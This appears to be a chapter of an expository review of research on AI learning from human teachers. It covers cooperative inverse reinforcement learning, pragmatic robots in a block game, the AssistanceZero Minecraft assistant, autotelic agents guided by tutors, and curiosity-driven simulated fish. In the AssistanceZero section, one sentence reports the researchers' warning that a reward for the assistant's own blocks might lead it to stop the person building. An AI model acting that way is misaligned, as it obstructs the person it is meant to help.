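To study teaching and learning together, researchers often use an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows at the start. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game under the name in their title. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, write it as

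$$\mathcal{G} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the world, and $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$ are the actions open to the human and the robot. $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given what both of them do. $\Theta$ is the set of possible goals, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward that both players receive if the goal is $\theta$. $P_0$ gives the probability of each starting state and goal, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate. Both players know all of this, but only the human knows which goal is the real one. To solve the game, we look for the pair of policies that makes the expected return as large as possible:

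$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The human's policy can depend on $\theta$, but the robot's can depend only on what it has observed.

With IRL, a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted her reward function would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's reward is instead higher when the person gets her coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that making coffee quickly while the robot watches is a poor way to teach it. The person would teach it better by explaining the steps, showing it where the spare coffee is, and letting it try.

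The human teaches because a better-informed robot earns more for both of them, even though the game contains no reward for teaching itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1 - \theta$. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

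Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, so the person likes paperclips slightly more. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that assumed she was working alone, and had no other information about $\theta$, would conclude that it was probably around 0.75. It would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, for a total of 47.84. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that she has no real preference and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. She loses 0.04 on her own items, but what the robot learns from her choice adds 3.2 to the value of its items.

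Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, solved a version of the game in which the human sometimes makes mistakes. In their simulated kitchen, a person wants soup, but the robot's best guess is that she wants salad. She waits one turn instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, because a teacher who wanted salad would have preferred to add spinach, but a literal robot fails to make this inference. With four possible recipes and a fairly rational simulated person, the pragmatic robot and its teaching partner cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for standard IRL. With a very erratic person, the figures were 29% and 24%. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later found a much faster way to solve such games exactly.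 This let them solve larger games, in which the simulated human again taught and the robot again interpreted her actions as teaching.

Fisac and colleagues warn that a game may have several equally good solutions. For example, a person might press a blue or red button to ask a robot for an object of that color. The natural code is for each button to mean its own color, but the opposite code works just as well if the person and the robot both use it. A robot that worked out a perfect code on its own would still have to check that the person was using the same one.

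### The wrong shape

Lazarski and Fisac describe a small task in which a person can't teach a literal learner in time. A person and a robot are building with blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. The person wants a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side. The robot thinks she may want an L, which needs one block at the side and one on top. She places the next block and the robot places the last. The pair earns a point for each correct block and loses a point for each wrong one.

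A literal learner assumes that the person places her block as if she were building alone. If she wanted the wide shape, she would certainly put it at the side. If she wanted the L, she might equally well put it at the side or on top, since the L needs both. Let $b$ be the robot's prior belief that she wants the wide shape. When she puts her block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{wide} \mid \text{side}) = \frac{1 \times b}{1 \times b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

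With a prior of 0.25, this comes to 0.5/1.25, or 0.4. The robot still rates the L as more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had put her own block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the L and would have completed it with a block at the side, so she gets an L either way.

Believing that she was more rational would not help the robot, because the formula already assumes that she never makes a mistake. Any doubt about this would only weaken the evidence. The robot will build the wide shape only if its belief passes 0.5, so its prior has to be above one third. Lazarski and Fisac call a robot like this incorrigible in the short term, meaning that the person cannot correct its course before it finishes. The game doesn't let her take the last block off or say "no", as a real person would.

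### How a pragmatic learner escapes

The pragmatic robot assumes that the person chooses her block with the robot's next move in mind. It models her as expecting a literal robot, which usually makes the better move but sometimes makes the worse one, following the same noisy choice rule that IRL programs use to model people.

Suppose the prior is 0.25 and the imagined robot's rationality parameter is 1. If the person puts her block at the side, the literal robot's belief in the wide shape rises to 0.4. It then expects 0.8 points from adding another block at the side and 1.2 from adding one on top, so it chooses the side with probability

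$$\frac{e^{0.8}}{e^{0.8} + e^{1.2}} \approx 0.40$$

If she puts her block on top, the literal robot infers with certainty that she wants the L and adds a block at the side with probability 0.88. The teacher can use these figures to work out how many points to expect from each choice.

| Where she puts her block | If she wants the wide shape | If she wants the L |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
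| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A teacher who wants the wide shape should therefore put her block at the side, and one who wants the L should put it on top. Someone building an L alone would not care which block came first, but a teacher should start with the top block because the robot is then less likely to misunderstand her.

The pragmatic robot reasons the same way. If she puts her block at the side, it concludes that she probably doesn't want the L, because if she did, she would have started with the top. Its belief that she wants the wide shape depends on how reliably it expects her to pick the better option. This belief rises from 0.25 to about 0.86 with a rationality parameter of 5, and to about 0.99 with a parameter of 10. The robot then adds the last block at the side to complete the wide shape.

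Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible result when a game meets two conditions. First, the teacher's best actions for each goal must be different from her best actions for any other goal. Second, these actions must let the pair score as highly as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The block game meets the second condition because an L is just as good whichever block comes first. The paperclip game does not, since the person has to give up a little reward to make her preference clear. The proof also assumes that the person always picks the better option, however small the difference.

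That last assumption is a strong one. In the example, the teacher has a reason to prefer one block over the other only because she imagines an imperfect robot. If she imagined a literal robot that never made a mistake, she would expect an L whatever she did, and could not use her choice to signal anything. If the imagined robot's rationality parameter were 10 instead of 1, a teacher who wanted the wide shape would expect to gain only about 0.04 points by choosing the side, a difference few people would notice.

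The first condition also limits which problems the method can handle. With two places to put a block and three possible shapes, at least two of the shapes would have to share a signal. Lazarski and Fisac leave such cases, which may take several steps to resolve, for future work. They tested the method only by calculation, without any human builders.

### When the person isn't teaching

Milli and Dragan object that a pragmatic robot may be wrong to assume that a person is teaching it. In the grass example, a pragmatic robot that sees a person on the pavement concludes that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on it if that were allowed. But the person may just be walking to work, in which case her staying on the pavement doesn't show that the grass is forbidden.

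They prove that in any game with a shared reward, a pragmatic robot paired with a person who isn't teaching does no better than a literal robot paired with a person who is. The proof has three steps. First, the pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a teaching person, so a literal robot can't do better with her. Second, a literal robot does at least as well with a teaching person as with a non-teaching one, because the teaching person chooses her actions to suit it. Third, the literal robot is by definition the best partner for a non-teaching person, so a pragmatic robot can't do better with that person.

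The table illustrates this with the block game, on the assumption that the wide shape is the goal a quarter of the time, as the robot believes, and that both robots always pick the move they think is best.

| Person and robot | Points if the goal is the wide shape | Points if the goal is the L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching, pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Teaching, literal | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Not teaching, literal | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
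| Not teaching, pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |

The pragmatic robot does badly in the last row because half of the people who want an L happen to start with the side block. It interprets this as a signal for the wide shape and spoils their L.

Milli and Dragan tested both kinds of robot on the paths people took in Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles. When people were only doing the task, the pragmatic robot inferred the reward function less accurately than the literal one, as expected. More surprisingly, it also did slightly worse when people had been asked to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant.

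One reason is that not everyone who tries to teach does so as the model predicts. The teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the teaching group. But when Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell only to 90%, which would still have left it ahead of the literal robot. People must therefore have departed from the model in other ways too.

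Giving the robot a more accurate model of people did not help. Milli and Dragan explain that a model can be better at predicting what people do but worse at inferring what they want. They construct a set of nine observations in which one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another does. But when we use Bayes' rule to infer the causes of that behaviour, the first model gives the true causes a probability of 0.125 and the second gives them 0.148. So although the pragmatic model closely matched where people placed keys in the study by Ying and colleagues, a robot using such a model wouldn't necessarily understand people better.

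Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot is easier to steer, whether or not its model of the person is accurate. The table partly supports this claim. Someone who wants the wide shape always gets it from the pragmatic robot and never from the literal one. Someone who wants an L can also always get it from the pragmatic robot once she learns to start with the top block.

The two sides use different standards. Milli and Dragan compare how well the robots do on average with people who behave as they already do. Lazarski and Fisac consider what a person could achieve if she adapted to the robot. This second standard makes sense for a robot that someone uses every day, because she can learn from the first spoiled L. For a robot that meets strangers, or learns from recordings of people who never knew it would watch them, the literal assumption looks safer. A robot could also try to work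 out whether anyone is teaching it, for example from eye contact or a remark such as "watch", but neither pair of researchers tested this.

### AssistanceZero and the Minecraft houses

Early assistance games usually had no more than about ten or twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created one with far more, based on Minecraft. A person and an artificial assistant build a house together in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each either empty or holding one of nine types of block. Only the person can see the plan of the finished house. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, too many to list. The pair earns a point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses a point for each mistake.

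The researchers first trained the assistant using proximal policy optimisation, the standard RL method that Kovač and colleagues used for the SocialAI School. The assistant trained alongside a simulated person, a network that imitated recordings of human builders. It learned to do almost nothing. The simulated person placed or removed about 200 blocks per house when working alone and 203 with the assistant present.

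It is easy to see why. Suppose the probability that a brick belongs in a certain position is $p$. Placing one there earns a point with probability $p$ and loses a point otherwise, so the expected reward is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

Building is worthwhile only if $p$ is above one half, and an assistant that knows nothing about houses will almost never be that confident. Early in training, it therefore mainly learns not to build, which prevents it from finding out when building would have helped. The shared reward makes learning harder because it also depends on the other player's actions. When Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and added some direct training in placing them, the simulated person still needed 191 actions. They warn that such a reward could be dangerous because it might encourage an assistant to stop the person from building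 so that it could do the work itself.

AssistanceZero, their own method, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. A single network with a memory of the game so far produces AlphaZero's two outputs, a policy and an estimate of future reward, along with two new ones. The first new output gives the probability of each type of block at every position in the finished house, and the second predicts what the person will do next.

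The assistant uses these predictions to plan. It imagines taking an action, picks a likely response from the person, and estimates the reward by averaging over the houses she might want:

$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta \in \Theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\,\hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

Here $h$ is the history of the game so far, $h'$ is the same history with the two imagined actions added, and $\hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$ is the network's estimate of the probability of house $\theta$. By repeating this many times, the assistant can find out which actions lead to good results several moves later. It also practices predicting houses whether or not it builds anything, so it doesn't get stuck the way the first assistant did.

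On houses it had not seen in training, AssistanceZero reduced the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158. It built about 27% of the house itself, and the pair completed 80% of the plan, compared with 71% for the simulated person alone. With a more realistic simulated person, who both imitated the recordings and planned ahead, the number of actions fell from 245 to 179.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with 16 real people, who each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with a human expert, and with an assistant trained by imitation, first of simulated builders and then of a human helper. The order varied, and participants didn't know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7, and the human expert's at 4.0. They also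 needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The study was small, but it is better evidence than the simulations because real people do things that a simulated person wouldn't.

### Learning from a correction

In one example, the assistant mistakenly built the walls of a house too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others. Participants in the study were impressed by its ability to correct mistakes in this way.

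After the person broke the block, AssistanceZero also changed what it did with blocks the person had not touched, and it did so during the game, without further training. A system that only reacted to approval or disapproval of single actions might have learned just to avoid placing that block. The natural explanation is that the broken block changed AssistanceZero's estimate of the whole house, and the other blocks did not fit the new estimate. This is much closer to using a representation of the person's goal than anything the agents in the SocialAI School did with pointing.

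We also know that the network contains such a representation because Laidlaw and colleagues trained it to produce one. During training, they compared its predictions with the true plan of each house, which the simulator could supply. A robot in a real kitchen would have no true plan to learn from. The researchers also defined a goal as a type of block for every position. The network can combine these into a house that nobody listed in advance, so it isn't limited to a short list of goals such as shelf or sink. But it can't represent that someone wants a house like her grandmother's, or just wants to enjoy building.

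It is less clear how much the assistant's actions depend on its explicit prediction of the house. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the planning and let the policy choose actions directly, the simulated person still needed only 158 actions. The policy shares most of its network with the part that predicts the house, but it doesn't take the finished prediction as input. It may have learned to use the relevant information during training, or learned more direct rules for what to build. The assistant does need to remember the game so far. Without a memory, it contributed nothing to the house on average, and the simulated person's actions rose from 154 to 192 in that comparison.

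The researchers could test the link directly by changing the predicted height of a wall while the assistant was planning, much as Li and colleagues moved the gaze point to a different fruit. If the assistant then built to the new height, that would show it was acting on its estimate of the goal. They could then switch off planning and repeat the test by altering the activity that both parts of the network share.

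The assistant also doesn't have to recognise that the person is correcting it. Most houses have walls with even tops, and the simulated person breaks blocks that don't belong, so a broken block at the top of a wall is good evidence that its neighbours don't belong either. The assistant could learn this from experience without representing anyone's wish to be understood. Laidlaw and colleagues list understanding pragmatic communication among the assistant's abilities, but the simulated person in training only imitated human builders and tried to finish the house. Any teaching that the assistant learned to interpret must have come from the recordings of those builders, half of which showed people building with a human helper.

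A person who breaks a block in the middle of a wall may be making a window and want the rest of the wall left alone, or she may have hit the wrong block by accident and want the assistant to put it back. An assistant that responded correctly in both cases, and still lowered the wall when she broke a block at the top, would be using her action as evidence of what she wanted. The accident is this game's closest equivalent to the dropped cup, because the assistant would have to restore something the person had just destroyed.

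## Agents that set their own goals and learn from a tutor

AssistanceZero's only goal was to build the house its partner wanted. A child, by contrast, has goals of her own, such as stacking cups, before anyone starts to teach her. Some researchers build agents that learn as such a child does. The agents mostly practise alone on goals they generate themselves, and a tutor occasionally steers them.

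### Choosing what to practise

The simplest intrinsic motivation is a bonus for novelty. The program counts the agent's visits to each state, $N(s)$, and pays a reward that shrinks as the count grows:

$$r_{\text{novelty}}(s) = \frac{k}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

With $k = 1$, the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. This bonus gets an agent out of the corner where it started, but doesn't depend on whether the agent is learning. A robot that shuffled a pack of cards would see a new order almost every time, and could collect bonuses forever without improving at anything.

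A reward for learning progress avoids this trap. Nguyen and Oudeyer (2018), in *Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills*, describe a robot, developed by 2013, that divides the possible outcomes of its movements into regions. Each time it aims for a goal, it records its competence $c$, a score for how close it can get. It then looks back over its last $\zeta$ attempts in the region and compares the older half with the newer half:

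$$\text{interest} = \frac{1}{\zeta}\,\Bigg|\sum_{\text{older half}} c_j - \sum_{\text{newer half}} c_j\Bigg|$$

Suppose a robot has tried each of three goals four times, and competence runs from 0 for complete failure to 1 for complete success.

| Goal | Last four scores | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Push the cup across the table (mastered) | 0.9, 1.0, 0.9, 1.0 | 0 |
| Lift a cup that someone has glued down (impossible) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
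| Stack the cup on another cup (learnable) | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.15 |

A bonus that only counted attempts would rate all three goals equally. Nguyen and Oudeyer's main rule chooses a region with a probability proportional to how far its interest exceeds the lowest interest of any region, so this robot would practise stacking every time. Another rule picks goals at random, so the robot would still find out if the glue gave way. The interest formula ignores the direction of change, so a skill that suddenly gets worse also becomes interesting. If the table were wet and the cup started to slide too far, the robot would practise pushing again.

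To pursue many goals with one network, an agent can learn a goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, which gives the probability of each action when the goal is $g$. The agent samples a goal, attempts it, and checks the result itself. Its reward $R(s, g)$ might be 1 if the state satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the following as large as possible:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p(g)}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, g)\right]$$

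Here $p(g)$ is how the agent chooses its own goals, which can depend on its learning progress, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate. An agent that represents, generates and pursues its own goals is called autotelic. Many such agents also learn from their failures by treating the outcome they reached as if it had been their goal. For example, if a robot drops a cup on the way to the shelf, it can use that attempt to learn how to put a cup on the floor.

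### A robot that decides whom to imitate

An agent can safely pretend that every outcome was intended when it reviews its own attempts, but this becomes a problem when it watches a teacher.

Nguyen and Oudeyer's simulated robot had to learn to land the float of a fishing line anywhere it could reach on a patch of water. Its arm had six joints, 25 numbers defined each movement, and the flexible line was hard to control. Most random movements put the float near the same spot. One of the researchers recorded 127 demonstrations for it by moving a real robot arm by hand. The learner made 5,000 movements of its own and received a demonstration after every 30. Each time, it briefly copied the movement with small variations, added where the float had landed to its possible goals, and went back to practising alone.

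By the end, the taught robot's average error was about half that of a robot that moved at random. It was also more accurate than robots that only practised alone or only imitated. The teacher was especially useful when the researchers made the space of possible goals 10,000 times larger. A robot working alone set goals across the whole space, although it could reach hardly any of them, while the taught robot kept its goals to the water around it.

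Human demonstrations also worked slightly better than those recorded from other robots, even though the learner could not reproduce the human movements exactly. The human's movements all had a similar shape, which made it easier for the learner to generalise between them.

The teacher aimed for particular points on a grid, but the robot recorded only where the float landed. A bad cast was still useful, because the robot was trying to learn to reach every part of the water, but the robot could not tell that the teacher had missed. If it watched a teacher drop a cup by accident, it would add a cup on the floor to its list of goals.

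In that experiment, the demonstrations came at fixed intervals. Nguyen and Oudeyer (2012), in *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals*, let the robot decide when to ask for one, whom to ask and what to copy. The robot, a simulated arm with one joint, learned to throw a ball to different distances and heights, and to place it at different angles, which meant almost stopping before letting go. Its three simulated teachers were one expert thrower and two expert placers, but it misread part of one placer's movements. With each teacher, it could mimic the movements or try to reach the same result in its own way. It could also practise alone, which gave it seven strategies.

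The robot kept a separate record of its progress with each strategy $\sigma$ in each region of outcomes:

$$\text{interest}(\sigma) = \frac{\text{average recent progress with } \sigma}{\kappa(\sigma)}$$

The cost $\kappa$ was 2 for asking any teacher and 1 for practising alone, so a teacher was worth asking only if the robot learned more than twice as fast with help.

Over 8,000 actions, the robot made fewer errors than robots restricted to a single strategy. It seldom asked the thrower for help with placing. Of the two placers, it misread the movements of one. It rarely mimicked that teacher, but it aimed for both placers' results about equally often. As its skills improved, it practised alone more often.

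The robot was only tracking its own progress, though its choices resemble a judgement about which teachers are competent and which are hard to follow. It would not be able to tell a careless teacher from one who was demonstrating a different task.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that most current AI systems lack even this much control over their own learning. Engineers decide when a model learns from data and when it learns by acting, and the model learns "essentially nothing" once people are using it. They propose an agent with three parts. System A would learn by observing and System B by acting, while System M would switch between them in response to signals such as uncertainty and prediction error. They do not present a working agent, but Nguyen and Oudeyer's robot already did a small part of what System M would do when it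 chose between learning from a teacher and practising alone.

The blueprint leaves open whether such an agent would understand its teacher. Dupoux and colleagues include direct gaze among the signals that animals recognise with built-in detectors and that could change how the agent learns. As Csibra pointed out about infants, a learner can respond to such a signal without inferring anything about minds. Dupoux and colleagues also describe "goal imitation" as reproducing the change that the learner observed, so after seeing the dropped cup, the agent would put another cup on the floor. Their suggestion that System A could infer goals from video, which would make inverse reinforcement learning possible, is more promising.

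### Why a pupil might need its own goals

Sigaud and colleagues argue that an agent needs goals of its own before ordinary people can teach it as they would teach a child. If all of an agent's rewards come from a person, it stops learning when that person leaves. Someone also has to supply each new task and monitor the agent's progress, which is too much work for most people. But an agent that ignored everyone would be useless, and perhaps dangerous. They propose an agent that chooses its own goals but lets a tutor influence the choice. They compare this to guided play, in which an adult steers a child's own discoveries, and cite educational research that finds guided play more effective than either free play or direct instruction.

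They also argue that teaching is largely about goals. In one study they discuss, a tutor helped 30 children with a building task. No child blindly copied the tutor's movements, and the children imitated only actions they could already perform fairly well. The demonstrations seem to have shown them what to do next rather than how to move. A pupil that could represent only movements would not learn this from a demonstration.

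This second argument is a reason for an agent to represent goals, but not to invent them. An agent with a goal-conditioned policy can take every goal from an instruction. People successfully corrected AssistanceZero by breaking a block, although it did not invent its own goals. Inventing goals mainly saves the tutor work, because the agent can keep learning between lessons.

### Goals from a tutor's words and suggestions

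Sigaud and colleagues describe three autotelic agents that can learn something from a tutor, though the tutors were simulated.

IMAGINE explores a virtual playground while a tutor describes some of the things it does. If the tutor says "you grasped a red rose", IMAGINE adds this to its possible goals. It uses these descriptions to train its own reward function, which estimates whether a scene matches a sentence, so it can later practise without the tutor. It also invents goals by swapping words that appear in similar sentences. For example, after descriptions of grasping a red rose, grasping a blue rose and pushing a red cup, it can set itself the goal of pushing a blue cup.

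DECSTR is an agent that moves blocks and represents its goals as relations between them, such as the red block being close to the blue one. It learns to reach these goals before it learns any language. A separate network then turns a tutor's sentence into several arrangements that would satisfy it. If the agent fails to reach one, it can try another.

GANGSTR works with five blocks and can break a goal into smaller ones, which it must do to build stacks of four or five. Its tutor keeps a map of the arrangements the agent has discovered. The tutor first suggests a goal at the edge of this map and, if the agent succeeds, suggests another that is one block move beyond it. The agent remembers both goals and practises them later. When the researchers varied the share of practice that involved the tutor from none to all, a moderate share worked best. This supports the comparison with guided play,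 at least when the tutor already knows every goal worth discovering.

Sigaud and colleagues compared the agents with a checklist drawn from research on how children learn. The table shows some of its items.

| Ability | IMAGINE | DECSTR | GANGSTR and its tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets its own goals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learns language | Partly | Partly | No |
| Models the tutor | No | No | Yes |
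| Learns by observing others | No | No | No |
| Recognises that someone is teaching | No | No | No |
| Learns pragmatically | No | No | No |

The "yes" for modelling the tutor seems generous. The explicit model in this system is the tutor's map of what the agent knows. The agent stores the tutor's suggestions and immediately pursues each one, and it doesn't need to represent why the tutor made it. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic agent would have to weigh the tutor's goals against its own. None of the three agents could ask questions or tell the tutor what it had understood.

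Researchers have since built several of the missing abilities, though in separate systems. In 2022, Bhoopchand and colleagues trained agents that learn by watching an expert within a single episode. In the same year, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues built teachers that choose revealing demonstrations and learners that infer goals from them, although the learners did not assume that anyone was teaching. In 2025, Ghose and colleagues built a cooking robot that asks questions when it is unsure what dish a person wants. Language models have also made fluent conversation much easier to add. Gaze2Act relies on a spoken keyword to signal when its user is choosing an object, so it avoids the problem of recognising communication.

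### From having goals to understanding someone else's

An agent with a goal-conditioned policy can use that policy to infer a teacher's goal, by estimating which goal would most probably have led it to act as the teacher did. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' learners inferred goals this way, and did so better when they were also rewarded for making their own goals easy to recognise.

But having the policy doesn't make an agent use it in this way. IMAGINE can represent the goal of pushing a blue cup, but its training never requires it to infer whether the tutor has that goal. An agent also needs to keep its own goals separate from the tutor's. If it sees her reach for a cup, it should be able to infer that she wants the cup without adopting that goal itself.

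An agent can also understand someone else's goals without having any of its own. The Bayesian program that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested on the infant videos only watched, and it judged almost all of the goal-related cases correctly. Having goals is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding another's. Having them does help when the teacher has a similar body and similar goals, because the agent starts with a set of possible goals and some experience of pursuing them. A robot that has practised only with shelves and sinks may still misunderstand a teacher who is taking the cup to the window.

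### Curiosity about other agents

None of the agents on Sigaud and colleagues' checklist had a reason to be interested in the tutor itself. Curiosity might give them one, since other agents are among the hardest things to predict.

In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) tested this idea by raising simulated fish in virtual copies of the tanks that biologists had used for zebrafish. Each fish saw through a single forward-facing camera and learned by RL, with curiosity as its only reward. The researchers tried four ways of calculating that reward. None rewarded the fish for swimming together, but the fish gradually formed groups anyway, much as young zebrafish do.

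To measure the attraction, the researchers used a rule from the zebrafish study. If a fish has $N_1$ neighbours on one side and $N_2$ on the other, the probability that it turns towards the first group is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + p_s\left(\frac{N_1}{N_1+N_2} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $p_s$ is the share of time it spends interacting with others. In zebrafish, $p_s$ rises from 0.01 at six days to 0.47 at 24 days and 0.54 in adults. An adult with two fish on its left and one on its right therefore turns left about 59% of the time. With all four kinds of curiosity, the simulated fish reached at least the adult value.

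McGraw and colleagues also raised orange and blue fish in separate groups, stopped their learning, and let each choose between the two colours. Most spent almost all their time near the familiar colour, whereas real zebrafish spent about 62% of their time there. The preference was weaker when the researchers cut the curiosity reward to a thousandth of its usual strength, and fish raised alone showed little or no preference.

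The researchers suggest that other fish are the least predictable things in a young fish's surroundings, so a curious fish learns to keep them in view. This could explain why the fish stay together without assuming that they understand where their neighbours are trying to go. A useful test would be to add a piece of weed that drifts just as unpredictably. If the fish followed that too, their behaviour would be social only because their companions were the most interesting things in the tank.

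Curiosity alone was not enough in *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025), which simulated the perceptual-crossing experiment. Two players move around a circle and feel a buzz whenever they touch something. A player can touch the other player, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that follows the other player at a constant distance. All three produce the same buzz, but both players feel it only when they touch each other.

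Each RL agent had a separate network that predicted whether it would feel a buzz at the next step. If the network gave its prediction a confidence of $p$, the curiosity reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - p & \text{if the prediction was right} \\ p^n & \text{if it was wrong} \end{cases}$$

The number $n$ controls how steeply the reward for a mistake rises with confidence. With $n = 2$ and a confidence of 0.9, a correct prediction earns 0.1 and a mistake earns 0.81, so the agent does best by looking for situations where its confident predictions are wrong. Across five runs with this reward, the agent showed no overall preference for the other agent. The prediction network was never perfect, so an agent could find mistakes by moving back and forth across the fixed object. The fish tank, by contrast, had little to look at except other fish.

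The researchers then replaced curiosity with rewards for reciprocal understanding. One version rewarded an agent for repeating a pattern of touches it had just felt, and for producing a pattern that then came back to it. Another used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another:

$$r = \left(I^{\text{out}}_{20} - I^{\text{out}}_{15}\right) + \left(I^{\text{in}}_{20} - I^{\text{in}}_{15}\right)$$

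$I^{\text{out}}$ measures how well the touches an agent causes by moving predict the touches it feels while standing still just afterwards. $I^{\text{in}}$ measures the link in the other direction, from touches it feels to touches it then causes. For each measure, the program takes the value over the last 20 short stretches of play and subtracts the value over the earliest 15 of those, so the agent gets more reward when the link is getting stronger. With either measure as the basis for reward, the agents spent much more time with each other than with shadows or fixed objects.

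This is good evidence that rewarding agents for responding to each other can make them seek each other out. But "understanding" is a strong word for it, because the reward measures whether patterns of touch depend on each other. A device that repeated an agent's movements back to it could score well without understanding anything.

Fernando and colleagues also gave one agent a private goal, which makes the experiment more like teaching. This agent saw a signal indicating which half of the circle its partner should be in. It earned a point for every step the partner spent there and lost a point for every step elsewhere. The partner could not see the signal and earned nothing for being in the right place. The partner did not cooperate without the reciprocal reward, but when that reward was included, the informed agent learned to guide the partner to the correct half.

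The partner did what the other agent wanted, but it may have just gone where it could get more of the interaction it found rewarding. The two agents had also trained only with each other, and Fernando and colleagues do not expect what the agents learned to work with a new partner.

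## What the internal representations of trained agents show

In Fernando and colleagues' last experiment, the partner went where the other agent wanted it to go, but its behaviour could not show whether it had inferred what the other agent wanted. Researchers can also look inside an agent's network, and they have found that trained agents often encode information about others without being explicitly trained to. It is harder to establish whether the agents use that information, and whether it is about anyone's goals.

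### Three agents and three landmarks

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks. At every step, all three receive the same reward:

$$r = -\sum_{i} \min_{j} d_{ij} - c$$

Here $d_{ij}$ measures how far agent $j$ is from landmark $i$, and $c$ is the number of collisions. (The paper omits the first minus sign, but the agents are meant to earn more by being closer.) The reward is highest when every landmark has an agent on it. The agents can't communicate, so each must choose a landmark that the others will leave free.

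Each agent receives 14 numbers, which give its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. Its network has two hidden layers and no memory, so it uses only the current observation. After training, the researchers recorded the networks' activity in 4,000 episodes of 25 steps. For each step, they trained a linear probe to predict which landmark each agent would end up on, and tested the probe on episodes not used in its training.

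The probe used an agent's first hidden layer to predict another agent's final landmark with 50 to 70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. It beat chance at the first step and improved during the episode. A probe that received the 14 raw input numbers did worse, so the first layer had made the information more explicit. Predictions from the second layer were also worse than those from the first, perhaps because the second layer is closer to the choice of action. Predictions from the action itself were no better than predictions from random noise.

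Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents model each other's intentions in a rudimentary way. But some of the probes' accuracy could come from an agent's own plan. If agent A is heading for landmark 1 and each landmark ends up with one agent, agent B must be going to landmark 2 or 3, so a probe that used only A's plan would be right half the time. A's network may also just compute which landmark is nearest to B, which would help a probe because agents often go to a nearby landmark. A linear probe can't calculate distances from raw coordinates, but a hidden layer can approximate them. Giving a probe the distances directly would show how much of the accuracy they explain.

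### Partners that never change their minds

With standard training, the agents developed favourite landmarks. In one training run, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which each agent covered a different landmark. A probe could predict agent 3's landmark in those episodes almost perfectly by always outputting "landmark 3", without using any information from the network.

To test how much the agents depended on such habits, Matiisen and colleagues paired one trained agent with two partners that always went straight to the same two landmarks. The trained agent only had to go to the third. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the team covered all three.

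| Landmark left free | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark 1 | 65 | 28 | 5 |
| Landmark 2 | 42 | 75 | 2 |
| Landmark 3 | 3 | 2 | 78 |

Three trained agents playing together scored 48%. When the stubborn partners left Agent 3's favourite landmark free, Agent 3 did better with them than with its usual partners, but it nearly always failed when they didn't. Other training runs showed a similar pattern. The stubborn partners revealed their destinations by heading straight for them, so an agent that acted on its partners' intentions should have coped easily.

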